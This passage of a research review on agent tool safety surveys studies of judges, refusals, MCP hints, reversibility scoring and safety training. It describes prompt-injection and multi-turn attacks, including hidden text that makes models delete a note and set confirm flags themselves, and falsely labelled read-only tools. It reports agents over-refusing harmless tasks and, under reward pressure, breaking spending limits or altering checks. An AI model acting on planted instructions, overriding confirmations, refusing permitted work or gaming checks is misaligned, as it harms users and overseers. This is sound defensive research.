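Training can be set up so that a tool's name is useless as a cue. Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Hammer* that a small tool-calling model, xLAM-1B-fc, became much less accurate when random strings replaced the names of tools and parameters, even though the descriptions still contained everything it needed. They then trained their own models with random names from the start. They also randomized the default values, moved them into the parameter descriptions, and changed the correct answers to match. Their models lost much less accuracy when the test names were random.

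They also trained a model from the same family of base models as xLAM-7B. It averaged 74.9 on five other tool-use benchmarks, against 67.7 for xLAM-7B, on a measure that penalizes both missing and incorrect calls. Some of this gain may have come from extra training examples in which no tool suited the request. In a separate test, masking more examples slowed learning on the training benchmark but improved results on a different one.

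As the share of extra examples increased, the model got better at recognizing that no tool fitted but worse at making correct calls. The best overall result came at a share of about 10%, which Lin and colleagues describe as specific to their model and data.

*Hammer* measures accuracy, but the same masking would keep the calendar agent from learning the tool rule. The agent could still learn the word rule, because the description would still contain "delete". Preventing that too would require descriptions that express the same effect in many ways, along with harmless tools whose descriptions use alarming words.

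### Judges that learn one dataset's cues

A developer can also have a separate model judge whether the agent's actions are safe. In *DRAFT*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned judges can fail badly on new data, although Millidge gives reasons to expect judgment to transfer well. Their judges read the full record of an agent's run and label it safe or unsafe. On data like its training set, a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B judge was right 80% to 92% of the time, depending on the dataset.

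Ordinary fine-tuned judges trained on AuraGen, a synthetic dataset, gave nearly the same label to everything in ASSEBench, a set of 2,293 runs labeled by people. Judges trained on ASSEBench also transferred poorly to AuraGen. They did well on R-Judge, but Wang and colleagues attribute this to its similarity to ASSEBench. Their own method held up better in the difficult transfers. In it, one trained component compresses the run into a short series of numerical vectors, and a second component labels the run using both the vectors and the full run.

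They suspect that the ordinary judges learned wording specific to one dataset. The experiment can't establish that, because the datasets also differ in their tools, risks and standards for what counts as unsafe. A judge that learned the first dataset's standard correctly could still fail on the second because the standard there is different.

Their examples of errors come closer to testing whether judges respond to labels or to effects. Two judges flagged a request to disarm the user's own home alarm whenever the user's phone joined the Wi-Fi. They also flagged an agent that only read a malicious file and identified it as malicious. In the opposite direction, an ordinary fine-tuned judge approved a run in which an agent looking for blood pressure pills recommended a bottle with that label, although the tool's result showed that the bottle held diabetes pills. The judge trained with the new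 method approved speeding up an assembly line without any safety check. Wang and colleagues selected these cases to illustrate failures, so the cases don't show how often judges make these mistakes.

### Alarming words and harmful outcomes in chat

Chat experiments vary wording and outcome separately on a larger scale, although they concern harmful requests and involve no tools. In *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) wrote 600 requests in groups of four. Each request combines a background sentence that sounds alarming or innocent with a question whose answer is dangerous or harmless. All 12 models they tested made errors on both kinds of mismatch between wording and outcome. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 18% of the dangerous requests with innocent wording and refused 65% of the harmless ones with alarming wording. Gemma-3-12B-IT answered 69% of the first kind and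 refused 18% of the second.

Wu and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on wording and reason too little about outcomes. Their results also let us calculate E − L, with refusing in place of asking. Here it is the refusal rate for dangerous requests with innocent wording minus the refusal rate for harmless requests with alarming wording. The difference is positive for all 12 models, ranging from about 8 to 42 percentage points, so outcomes influenced refusals more than wording did, though only slightly more in some models.

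They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples in three versions: answers alone, answers with reasoning about safety, and answers with reasoning about consequences.

| Training | Dangerous requests answered | Harmless requests refused | E − L |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6% | 26.0% | 13.4 points |
| Answers only | 14.8% | 68.8% | 16.4 points |
| Safety reasoning | 19.5% | 55.0% | 25.5 points |
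| Consequence reasoning | 16.7% | 53.2% | 30.1 points |

Training on answers alone mostly made the model refuse more requests of every kind. Training on reasoning about consequences made it best at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but only slightly better than training on general reasoning about safety, and the model still refused twice as many harmless requests as before.

Harmless wording can also act as a cue for caution. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, a 2026 study of refusals in chat models, removed the harmful part of harmful training requests, leaving ordinary events and pleas for help. After safety training, models refused many of these harmless texts, but refused fewer as the researchers reworded them to be less like the original requests. A calendar agent could similarly learn to associate caution with a neutral phrase that happened to appear in conversations where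 it asked before acting. A test that varied only words like "delete" would miss this.

A model that fails in this way may still have information about outcomes. Wu and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, on requests whose wording and outcome matched, then tested it on the mismatched requests. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the probe identified dangerous outcomes almost perfectly, but its accuracy fell in later layers. The model did not consistently use that information in its decisions. However, the probe may have detected some other difference between the dangerous and harmless requests, and a classifier's success in extracting information does not show that the model uses it.

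For agents, *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) isolates the effect of a harmful request by giving the agent the same web address and asking it either to summarize the page or to use it for something harmful. An equivalent test for accidents would keep an honest request fixed and vary the tool's name and effect. A probe could be trained on tools whose names match their effects, then applied to the mismatched `tidy_order` and `purge_preview`. This could help show whether an agent failed to recognize a permanent effect or recognized it and acted anyway. An agent that failed to recognize the effect would need to learn to infer effects from descriptions, while one that acted anyway would need to learn to stop.

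## Whether agents can judge an unfamiliar tool's risk from its documentation

To use an unfamiliar tool carefully, an agent must read what the tool does, infer who or what the call will affect, judge whether anyone could undo the effect, and act on that judgment. A mistake at any of these steps can lead to the same result, a call made without confirmation, so researchers have to test each step separately to learn which one fails.

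### From a description to a decision

Suppose the shop adds a tool called `merge_accounts`, which takes two account numbers. Its description reads, "Moves all orders and addresses from one customer account to another, then closes the first account." A customer named Ana Ruiz writes that she has two accounts and wants only one. A search for her name returns two accounts.

The description is enough for the first step. The second step takes some inference, because the description mentions accounts but not people. If the accounts belong to two women with the same name, one will see the other's home address, and the other will lose her login. For the third step, *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever acted must be able to write it back alone, and no outsider may have seen the change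 or acted on it. Nothing in the description suggests that the shop records which order came from which account, and the agent has no tool for reopening a closed account. The agent should treat the merge as permanent, check that both accounts belong to this customer, and ask before going ahead.

Suppose that closing an account also cancels its gift-card balance, but the tool's description leaves this out, so the agent can't learn it by reading carefully. Asking the customer to confirm helps less than usual, because the agent won't mention the gift card and she will agree without knowing what she would lose. An agent that looked up both accounts first might notice a $40 balance and find out what would happen to it, but that takes general knowledge of how shops work.

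Whether an action can be undone may also change after the call. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a file from a saved copy brought back the original text but erased any edits someone else had made since. They also graded 536 real tools on a five-level scale of reversibility. When Sufi reviewed a sample, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft grades and 67 were stricter. Sufi accepted most of these ratings in batches from an AI's suggestions, so the comparison doesn't properly test whether people agree. But some of the differences came from real ambiguities that an agent with only the description also faces, such as whether outside observation counts and who can perform the recovery.

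### Knowing, recognizing and acting

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested some of these steps separately. They took their scenarios from ToolEmu, a test environment with 144 test cases and 311 tools. A language model simulates the result of each tool call, so researchers can test risky tools without building them or causing real losses. Tang and colleagues ran several agents through the cases, collected 934 runs, and kept 328 distinct ones that contained a risky action.

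Each run provided three tests. In the knowledge test, a model reads a short summary, for example that a user's disk is nearly full and an agent deleted files without checking whether they were important, and answers whether this is risky. In the identification test, the model reads the run itself, including the user's request, the tool calls and their results. In the execution test, the model takes over just before the risky action and continues the task. It passes this test only if an evaluator model gives it the highest of four safety scores.

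The last two columns of the table repeat the execution test with added safeguards:

| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution | With safety prompt | With verifier and restatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.5% | 77.1% | 25.6% | 50.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 99.4% | 60.4% | 18.6% | 49.1% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
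| GPT-4o-mini | 99.4% | 82.0% | 8.5% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |

The near-perfect knowledge scores are limited evidence that models can judge risk. When a summary mentions unverified files, the model doesn't have to notice for itself that no check took place, as it would when reading the run. Also, every scenario in the first two tests is risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%.

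The execution scores probably understate how often these agents act safely in general, because Tang and colleagues kept only situations in which some agent had already done something risky, and an agent fails if even a small risk remains. The scores do show that a model can take an action that it calls risky when it reads about it. The size of this gap between judgment and action was unrelated to the models' general ability. Tang and colleagues suspect that the gap arises because developers do most safety training in chat, but they did not test this.

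A prompt with safety guidelines raised the average pass rate across eight models from 14% to 45%. A verifier raised it to 69%. The verifier is a second copy of the same model that reviews each proposed action and sends back criticism, after another component has restated the run in general terms. In one case about sharing financial data, the verifier's criticism without the restatement was about details such as the date range. With the restatement, the criticism was that the agent was about to send sensitive information without the user's consent.

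Because the verifier has the same weights as the agent, its success suggests that the agent had much of the necessary knowledge but did not use it when choosing an action. This fits Millidge's argument that judging is easier than acting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's helpfulness also rose from 0.99 to 1.45 on a scale from 0 to 3, so the gains did not come from refusing everything. But the experiment included only risky situations, so it can't show how often the verifier would interrupt harmless work.

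### What newer models do

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It turned 157 recorded runs in which danger arises without an attacker into 1,249 test items, many by changing one feature of the situation. For example, the user asks for a computer to be shut down at midnight, and it is running either video-editing software or an intensive-care monitor. The model then writes its next thought and action.

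The strongest models acted unsafely in 5.4% to 7.4% of items where the agent could do what the user asked and avoid the danger. They did so in 26.8% to 40.0% of items where any way of fulfilling the request causes harm, so the agent has to ask, warn, propose something else or refuse. General open-weight models outside that group acted unsafely in 57.9% to 82.6% of these harder items.

The strongest models therefore acted safely in at least 60% of the harder cases, compared with at most 26% in Tang and colleagues' execution test. Some of that difference is probably real progress, but how much is unclear, because Shang and colleagues' judges checked for one specified risk, while Tang and colleagues' evaluator penalized any risk.

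Agents most often acted unsafely by carrying out the request without mentioning the risk. This suggests a failure to recognize danger, which is a different emphasis from Tang and colleagues' results. However, a model may recognize a risk without writing it down, and human raters agreed less about whether a model had recognized a risk than about whether its action was safe. Even when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct described the future harm in its reasoning, about half of its actions were unsafe.

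Removing a chance to review the action before it took effect changed 45 of 86 safe responses to unsafe ones. An agent reasoning about consequences should become more careful when nobody can intervene. In one scenario, though, the user gives advance approval to share customer data and then becomes unavailable. An agent that shares the data may be relying on that approval, so not every such change is a failure to notice danger.

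Neither study controls how familiar the tools are. A model that recognizes the danger of deleting files may be relying on the many reports of lost files in its training data, and it won't have such reports for a company's own `merge_accounts` tool.

### Scoring, blocking and trying out

Other researchers have developed layers that assess a call before or while the agent works, without changing the model's weights. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeToolBench*, have a language model score each call on nine dimensions:

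| Object of the assessment | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| The tool | Sensitivity of the inputs it needs, type of operation, scope of its impact |
| The user's request | Sensitivity of the data, harmfulness, urgency, frequency of tool use |
| Both together | Fit between request and tool, sensitivity of the actual values |

The scores for a tool come from its description, so a developer can compute them once and store them. The method adds the scores together, so low scores in some categories can hide a serious problem in another. For example, `merge_accounts` would score high for its type of operation but low for its inputs, which are account numbers, and its scope, which is one or two customers.

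The benchmark has 1,200 risky instructions from 16 everyday domains, such as banking and medicine. Scoring improved detection in all four models tested, but they still missed risks, especially those that arise from the combination of request and tool. Because Xia and colleagues removed instructions that GPT-4o rated as less risky, the benchmark measures missed dangers but not false alarms. It also mixes the two kinds of caution. For instance, urgency raises the score because a person who wants all logs deleted immediately may be hiding something, which has little to do with accidents.

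Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, focus on reversibility. A person writes down in advance how each tool's effect can be reversed, and a program searches these entries for a way to undo the proposed call. An exact inverse can score up to 1. An action that the agent can only partly make up for, such as a booking with a cancellation fee, scores w(1 − ℓ), where w is the author's confidence in the entry and ℓ is the loss. Actions that use something up or have external side effects score 0. A sequence of undo steps gets the score of its weakest step:

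φ(π) = min φ(u), over all steps u in the sequence π

The program blocks calls that score below 0.80. A booking with full confidence and a loss of 0.25 scores 0.75, so it is blocked. Taking the minimum prevents several harmless effects from masking a permanent one, as they could in a sum.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service. Average task reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Four models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on airline tasks, but stronger models often scored lower with POLAR, and the largest open model tested, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213 in retail. One likely reason is that the tested version refuses a low-scoring call even if the customer has agreed to it. Reward measures completed tasks, so the results do not show how much harm POLAR prevented. POLAR also does not infer a tool's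 risk from its documentation. A person has to do that in advance for every new tool.

*Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes ToolShield, a method that has the agent assess a new tool's risks itself. The agent reads the tool's documentation, invents situations in which the tool could do harm, and tries them in a sandbox, an isolated copy where mistakes don't matter. It then writes notes on what it learned and keeps them in its context for later work. This gives a language-model agent something like the practice that Srinivasan and colleagues' robot had before its new task.

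Li and colleagues tested ToolShield on 365 harmful tasks split over several messages. An attacker might first give a deletion command the alias "backup" and later ask the agent to run "backup". The method reduced the attack success rate by 30% on average, and by 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Notes written by one model also helped other models. These tasks were all harmful, so the attack success rate does not measure whether the agent became reluctant to do legitimate work. For preventing accidents, the method's main advantage is that a trial can reveal what the documentation omits. An agent that merged two test accounts could see the gift-card balance disappear, if the sandbox reproduces gift cards.

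### Four hints about every tool

The Model Context Protocol offers a simpler source of information. A server, the program that provides the tools, can attach four hints to each one:

| Hint | Meaning when true | Assumed value if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy something, as opposed to only adding | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
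| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with external entities | True |

A tool without hints therefore counts as potentially destructive, much as in Millidge's default for uncertain outcomes. The protocol's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), stresses that hints are advisory and guarantee nothing. The host, which is the program the user works in, must treat them as untrusted unless it trusts the server. Hints are intended mainly for the host, which can use them to decide when to show a confirmation prompt. Kovalenko and Redchych included such labels in the text a model trained on, but this had little effect on unconfirmed calls in their shop.

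Even accurate hints can miss a permanent effect. The Model Context Protocol's reference documentation says a tool that only adds things is not destructive, so a server could truthfully mark `place_order` as non-destructive because it only adds an order, even though it charges a card. Hints also describe tools one at a time, so they can miss risks that come from combining tools. Searching a mailbox is fairly safe unless the same agent can also send what it finds to a stranger. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs with a rule that tracks whether the agent has already read data. The rule flagged the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could trace, while a simple rule based on reading and writing flagged 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it raised the number of approval requests by only nine, from 1,895. All 11 additional detections depended on treating a visit to a web page as a way for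 data to leak.

In most software, the hints have no effect on approval. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, traced what happens to a call in 41 popular open-source hosts and developer kits. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive made no difference because the host asked for approval of every call or of none, and 32 had no approval step by default. The researchers also estimate that 90% of destructive tools in the protocol's official registry lack any server-side confirmation. The model's own judgment is therefore the only safeguard in many setups.

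Agents can misjudge a tool's risk even when its documentation describes a safeguard. Yao and colleagues gave inexpensive models a deletion tool with a `confirm` parameter. Text the models would read contained a hidden instruction to delete an extra note. Models tried to delete that note in 169 cases and set `confirm` to true themselves in 127 of them, although the hidden text never mentioned the parameter. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never tried to delete the note.

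### Missing, vague and false documentation

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the hints of 98,291 tools from servers in the official registry. They found that 26.0% of tools had no hints and only 3.1% were marked as destructive. The 26.0% figure is misleadingly low because a single publisher supplies 45% of the tools and fills in all four hint fields on each. Without that publisher, 47.2% have no hints. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no hints on 58.8% of tools in a smaller random sample of 2,766, and each server had annotated either all its tools or none. Whether a hint is missing therefore depends more on the server's author than on how dangerous the tool is.

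Hosts could catch most destructive calls by asking the user about every tool that lacks a hint marking it as safe. Yao and colleagues calculate that this would cut the share of combinations of application and destructive tool with no enforced approval from 60.7% to 5.4%. But users would also see many more prompts about harmless tools. Among tools that the screening program had flagged but that turned out to be harmless, the share of combinations that prompt the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code suggests that people who see so many prompts will soon stop reading them.

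Descriptions rarely make up for absent hints. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) classifies only 7% of 1,856 tool descriptions as containing security guidance. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) identifies 18 kinds of flaw in tool descriptions and finds that inaccurate or unclear ones change which tool a model selects. It measured selection, not caution, but an agent that misunderstands a tool's purpose is unlikely to understand its side effects.

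Some of a tool's side effects are visible only in its parameters. An AI system helping with Waghmare and Sufi's review rated `browser_find`, which searches a web page, as having no effects to reverse. It had overlooked an optional parameter that makes the tool write its output to a file. The parameter was in the documentation, so a closer reading would have caught the mistake.

False documentation is harder to deal with. The 5.4% of combinations that would remain unapproved involve destructive tools whose hints mark them as read-only or non-destructive. Some of these hints may be mistakes, but a malicious server can also mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. If the name, description and hints all agree on something false, the agent has no mismatch to notice, and it will make the call even if it reasons perfectly about the stated consequences. A trial in a sandbox could expose the deletion,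 unless the server deletes nothing during trials. The protocol's maintainers advise against relying on hints for guarantees and recommend limiting what the tool can reach, through sandboxing or network controls.

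## Safety-trained agents tested on tool domains left out of training

The confirmation behavior that Kovalenko and Redchych's models learned with office tools did not transfer to a shop environment. Other researchers have trained agents to resist harmful instructions in one set of environments and tested them in another, and most report better results.

### From a file system to eight other domains

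In *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained agents on data from 55 of a benchmark's 70 file-system tasks and tested them on its tasks for a note-taking service, a terminal, a database and five websites. In this benchmark, which Li and colleagues used to test ToolShield, a user spreads each harmful aim over several messages.

The ReDiR method trains a model on refusals it can already produce. The researchers stated each harmful aim plainly to the model, with the same tools and instructions as in the original conversation, and kept the responses in which it refused and ended the task. They then trained it to give the same refusal in the original conversation, just after the user's last message. Filtering left only 36 of these examples, from 21 tasks, and they added 20 harmless ones.

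The agent's original weights stay the same. A copy of the model with a small adapter reads the whole conversation and compresses it into eight vectors. The program appends them to the conversation as if they were eight extra words, and the original model writes its next action. This happens before every action. Training adjusts the adapter and the inputs that produce the vectors to minimize

L = L_safe + 3 · L_keep

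L_safe falls as the refusals become more probable. L_keep measures how far the vectors shift the model's output probabilities on the harmless examples, so minimizing it helps limit changes to ordinary work.

The table gives the attack success rate on the 295 tasks in the eight held-out domains:

| Model | No defense | ToolShield | MAGE | ReDiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.0% | 51.9% | 25.4% | 6.1% |
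| Ministral-3-8B | 41.0% | 26.1% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63.4% | 49.2% | 33.6% | 6.8% |

MAGE keeps a memory of safety-relevant events and has a second model assess each proposed action. Dai and colleagues trained that model on the same 55 tasks. They also let ToolShield explore only the file system, although Li and colleagues designed it to explore every new tool, so ToolShield's figures understate what it can do in normal use. With ReDiR, agents explicitly stopped in 86% to 98% of the held-out tasks, so inability to finish the attack doesn't explain the low attack success rates.

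Two of the eight domains, terminal and database, were not completely held out, because the researchers compared training settings on small samples that included tasks from both. Removing the extra weight on the opening words of each refusal raised attack success from 0% to 33.3% on 30 sample tasks. But in the six domains outside those samples, the attack success rate for Qwen3.5-9B works out to 5.8%, about the same as its overall rate.

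ReDiR caused no needless refusals in 50 harmless tasks, while MAGE caused them in five. Only 30 of those tasks were outside the file system and none used the websites, so ReDiR's true rate of needless refusals in new domains could still be as high as about 10%. An agent can also fail a task without refusing it, but Dai and colleagues report task completion only on a separate benchmark, AgentDojo.

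AgentDojo tests a different threat, instructions planted in tool results. ReDiR lowered attack success there from 20.7% to 13.1% for Qwen3.5-9B, from 17.1% to 11.8% for Ministral, and from 4.1% to 3.5% for Gemma. Completion of harmless tasks rose by 5 points for Qwen and fell by 1 to 2 points for the others. MAGE cut attack success to about 1% or less, but completion fell by 7 to 14 points.

The benchmark uses the same attack templates in every domain, so the held-out domains combine new tools with familiar templates. In these domains, ReDiR reduced attack success by at least 89% relative to the unmodified agent. On AgentDojo, where the threat was also new, it reduced attack success by 15% to 37%. AgentDojo differs in other ways too, including the program that runs the agent, but the contrast suggests that ReDiR's effectiveness depends more on the kind of attack than on the tools.

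### New environments, familiar attacks

Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHazard*, trained agents against planted instructions directly. They had a language model write simulated workplaces as programs, and used 60 for training and 28 others for testing. The agents first learned by SFT from successful runs without attacks. They then learned by RL in environments with attacks, with the reward

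R = R_task − R_injected

R_task measures how much of the user's task the agent completed, and R_injected measures how much of the attacker's task it completed. An agent that does nothing scores zero, so it gains nothing by refusing everything.

| Model and test | Attack success before | After SFT | After SFT and RL with attacks | Harmless task completion, before → after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
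| Qwen3-4B, new environments | 25.1% | 29.9% | 22.8% | 38.2% → 70.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, AgentDojo | 14.2% | 14.7% | 7.2% | 30.0% → 41.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, new environments | 36.1% | 22.5% | 18.1% | 67.6% → 75.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, AgentDojo | 29.2% | 27.8% | 18.3% | 43.1% → 52.1% |

The 28 new test environments use the same six attack templates as the training data, while AgentDojo was built by other researchers. The shared templates gave no consistent advantage. For the larger model, attack success fell proportionally more in the new environments than on AgentDojo, but for the smaller model it fell more on AgentDojo. Most of the larger model's improvement in the new environments came from SFT, which included no attacks, so practice with the templates can't explain that part of the improvement. Mou and colleagues also report that the trained models resisted attack strategies absent from training.

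### Plan, check, then act or refuse

In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) trained agents to write out their safety checks, unlike ReDiR, which adds vectors that nobody can read. In their method, MOSAIC, the agent writes a plan and may then write a check that considers possible harm, permissions and whether the action can be undone. It then calls a tool, gives a final answer, or calls a refusal tool that ends the task.

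The training tasks come from Agent-SafetyBench, which has about 2,000 tasks in 349 environments. The agent attempts each task four times, and a judge model compares every pair of attempts. The safety part of the reward for attempt i is

Aᵢ = Σ P(i, j), over the other three attempts j

P(i, j) is 1 if the judge prefers attempt i to attempt j, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. An attempt that wins two comparisons and ties one scores 2.5. RL then makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely. If the judge instead labeled each attempt separately as acceptable or unacceptable, four acceptable attempts would get the same score and the agent would learn nothing from their differences. The full reward also favors correct formatting and penalizes long turns.

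Agarwal and colleagues tested the agents on benchmarks they had not used in training. AgentHarm pairs harmful tasks with harmless ones that differ only in intent. Agent Security Bench supplies the last two columns, which cover planted instructions and ordinary tasks:

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless counterparts refused | Planted instructions followed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
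| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 40% → 33% | 90% → 84% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 46% → 43% | 44% → 85% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 98% → 98% | 34% → 39% | 30% → 18% | 84% → 79% |
| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 28% → 39% | 78% → 91% |

Qwen2.5-7B improved most in safety, and its score for harm done on AgentHarm fell from 0.18 to 0.09. Phi-4 became more useful but less safe. AgentHarm pairs harmful tasks with harmless ones, so the gap between a model's refusal rates on the two shows how well it distinguishes harmful from harmless intent. After training, the gap widened from 61 to 72 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 51 to 69 for Phi-4, but narrowed from 73 to 66 for Qwen3-4B and from 64 to 59 for Qwen3-30B. The two Qwen3 models refused more harmless tasks, with little or no increase in refusals of harmful ones.

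Most of these results come from one training run per model, so small differences mean little. In six further runs, Qwen2.5-7B refused between 75% and 94% of harmful tasks. It completed at least 90% of ordinary tasks in each of those runs, so the drop to 84% was probably due to chance.

On PrivacyLens, which tests for leaks of private information, Qwen2.5-7B's leak rate fell from 32% to 26% while its helpfulness rose slightly. Phi-4's leak rate fell from 38% to 32%, but among its helpful responses the rate barely changed, from 42% to 41%.

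These benchmarks have new tools and tasks, but the main threats were familiar because Agent-SafetyBench already includes harmful requests and planted instructions. Models also have some of the necessary knowledge before the training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused no harmful AgentHarm tasks when they had no refusal tool. With the MOSAIC prompt and a refusal tool, but no training, both refused over 90% of the harmful tasks, along with 19% and 24% of the harmless counterparts, respectively.

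### Permissions that no longer apply

The experiments so far involve an attacker. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) instead gives an agent legitimate tasks with stated limits, such as a spending allowance. Every task can be done within the rules, but breaking them can earn a higher task reward than any permitted strategy. Shen trained two versions of Qwen3.5-4B with RL. The task-trained version received only the task reward. The safety-trained version lost 1 point if it broke a rule at any time during the run, even if the final state complied with the rules.

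For the transfer test, both versions trained on Validation, where the agent repairs a piece of work and publishes evidence that it passes the required checks. Possible violations include altering the checks and publishing outdated evidence. Shen then tested both versions on Allocation, where the agent distributes resources over several periods and must not overspend. A violation counts as profitable if it earns more than the best permitted strategy could. The task-trained version committed profitable violations in 45.2% of its 62 runs, compared with 27.4% of 62 runs for the safety-trained version.

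The untrained model's rate was 32.3%, so most of that gap exists because training on task reward alone made the agent worse. Counting all violations, the safety-trained version broke the rules in 39 of 62 runs, as often as the untrained model. It broke no rules in 48 runs on Validation, where it was trained, but safety training brought little improvement over the untrained model on the new task. When Shen raised the spending limit, the safety-trained version did slightly more useful work than the untrained model, so the training hadn't made it too cautious.

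Another set of tests measured whether an agent wrongly applies a permission to a situation it doesn't cover. The agents had trained on Allocation and on a task that limited calls to an outside service. All accounts shared one allowance of calls in training, but in the test each account had its own, and calls left over on one could not be used on another. The overall limit was high enough for all the work, so an agent that tracked only the total would have no reason to stop.

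| Out of 96 runs | Untrained | Task-trained | Safety-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable violations | 15 | 75 | 3 |
| Any violation | 33 | 78 | 15 |
| Lawful use of extra calls when Shen raised the limits | 60 | 95 | 94 |

The last row comes from separate runs that allowed more calls. The safety-trained agent used the extra calls, so it had not simply learned to make fewer calls.

Permission can also expire during a task. In one workflow, the agent prepares a release and obtains a passing report. The owner then changes the validation rule, and a later review replaces the terms of the approval. The release is still correct and the tools still accept the old documents, but the agent needs a new report and a new approval. The safety-trained agent finished without a violation in 89.1% of 64 runs, compared with 67.2% for the untrained model and 53.1% for the task-trained agent. All three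 completed the work in every run, so a test of only the finished product would have found no difference.

In a harder version, the owner also revokes permission to use an outside vendor and later grants a new permission that covers different data. The safety-trained agent's rate on this version was only 56.3%, against 42.2% for the untrained model. Shen also moved the simpler workflow into four other settings with new tool names and descriptions. The safety-trained agent finished safely in 40 to 42 of 48 runs in warehousing, finance and manufacturing, but in only 22 in public services. The untrained model finished safely in 27 to 37 runs in the first three settings and 13 in public services.

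The shop agent faces the same problem when a customer agrees to cancel an order for a full refund and the refund terms change before the agent cancels it. The customer's consent no longer covers the cancellation. In Shen's tasks, though, the instructions state which rules apply. The agent has to keep track of those rules and resist the reward for breaking them, but it doesn't have to work out from a tool description that an action is dangerous.

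### Danger in the request and danger in the effect

If someone tells a shop agent to cancel a stranger's orders out of spite, the agent can recognize the danger from the request alone, even if the shop renames every tool. When an honest customer writes "cancel my lamp order", the agent has to understand what `cancel_order` does to see why it should ask before acting, and it has to work this out again for every new tool.

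This difference probably explains much of why these results look better than those for confirmation. In Dai and colleagues' held-out domains, the harmful aim is present in the conversation whatever the tools are. Planted instructions are likewise text that departs from what the user wanted. Developers had also already trained the models to refuse requests on many subjects, and ReDiR's examples consist of such refusals. The correct response is the same in every domain, because the agent can end the task whatever tools it has. Confirmation requires the agent to identify the risky call and then continue the task.

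Training can teach an agent to ask for permission but make asking depend on the request rather than the tool. In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025) rewarded agents for carrying out benign requests, refusing malicious ones and asking before sensitive ones. When the agent asked, a simulated user answered yes or no at random, and the agent earned the reward only if it respected the answer. For requests labeled benign, however, the agent earned the reward only by acting without asking, even if the tool was sensitive. This gives the agent little reason to check a tool's effect when the request seems harmless.

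Sha and colleagues did not hold out a set of tools, so their results are weaker evidence about transfer. Their trained models scored 86% to nearly 100% on the researchers' own tests of malicious and sensitive requests, but 44% to 89% on a public benchmark. The larger model's accuracy on a standard tool-use benchmark fell from 95.5% to about 68%. Training against harmful users did not reliably protect against planted instructions. On one version of a public test, it raised the attack success rate against the larger model from 12.4% to 51.4%, although the rate fell on a harder version and for the smaller model. Adding training on malicious tool results reduced the 51.4% rate to 3.0%.

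Dai and colleagues' harmless tasks are not designed to look risky, so they can't show whether ReDiR would stop an agent from doing permitted work that resembles an attack. A stricter test would separate how dangerous a task looks from whether the agent should do it, as Yang and colleagues did in *AgentBoundary*. In 16 of the 17 systems they tested, the most common failure on matched tasks was to handle the forbidden task safely but not complete the permitted one.

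They also trained a separate model to rewrite an agent's reasoning just before it acts. The training data included agents complying with forbidden tasks and refusing permitted ones, and came from different groups of tasks than the test. With the added model, GPT-5.5's completion of permitted tasks that looked risky rose from 28.7% to 57.8%. Its safety on forbidden tasks that looked routine did not change, but its safety over all tasks fell from 99.4% to 95.5%. A method that instead generates a program to block unsafe calls lowered completion to 18.2%. Correcting needless refusals as well as unsafe actions can evidently teach a distinction between forbidden tasks and permitted ones that look risky, which blocking alone does not. However, the added model receives the tools' names but not their descriptions or the details of the proposed call, so it has to rely on evidence in the request and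 earlier results. The experiment therefore does not test whether an agent can learn caution from an unfamiliar tool's documented effect.

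## Anthropic's experiments on teaching reasons rather than demonstrations

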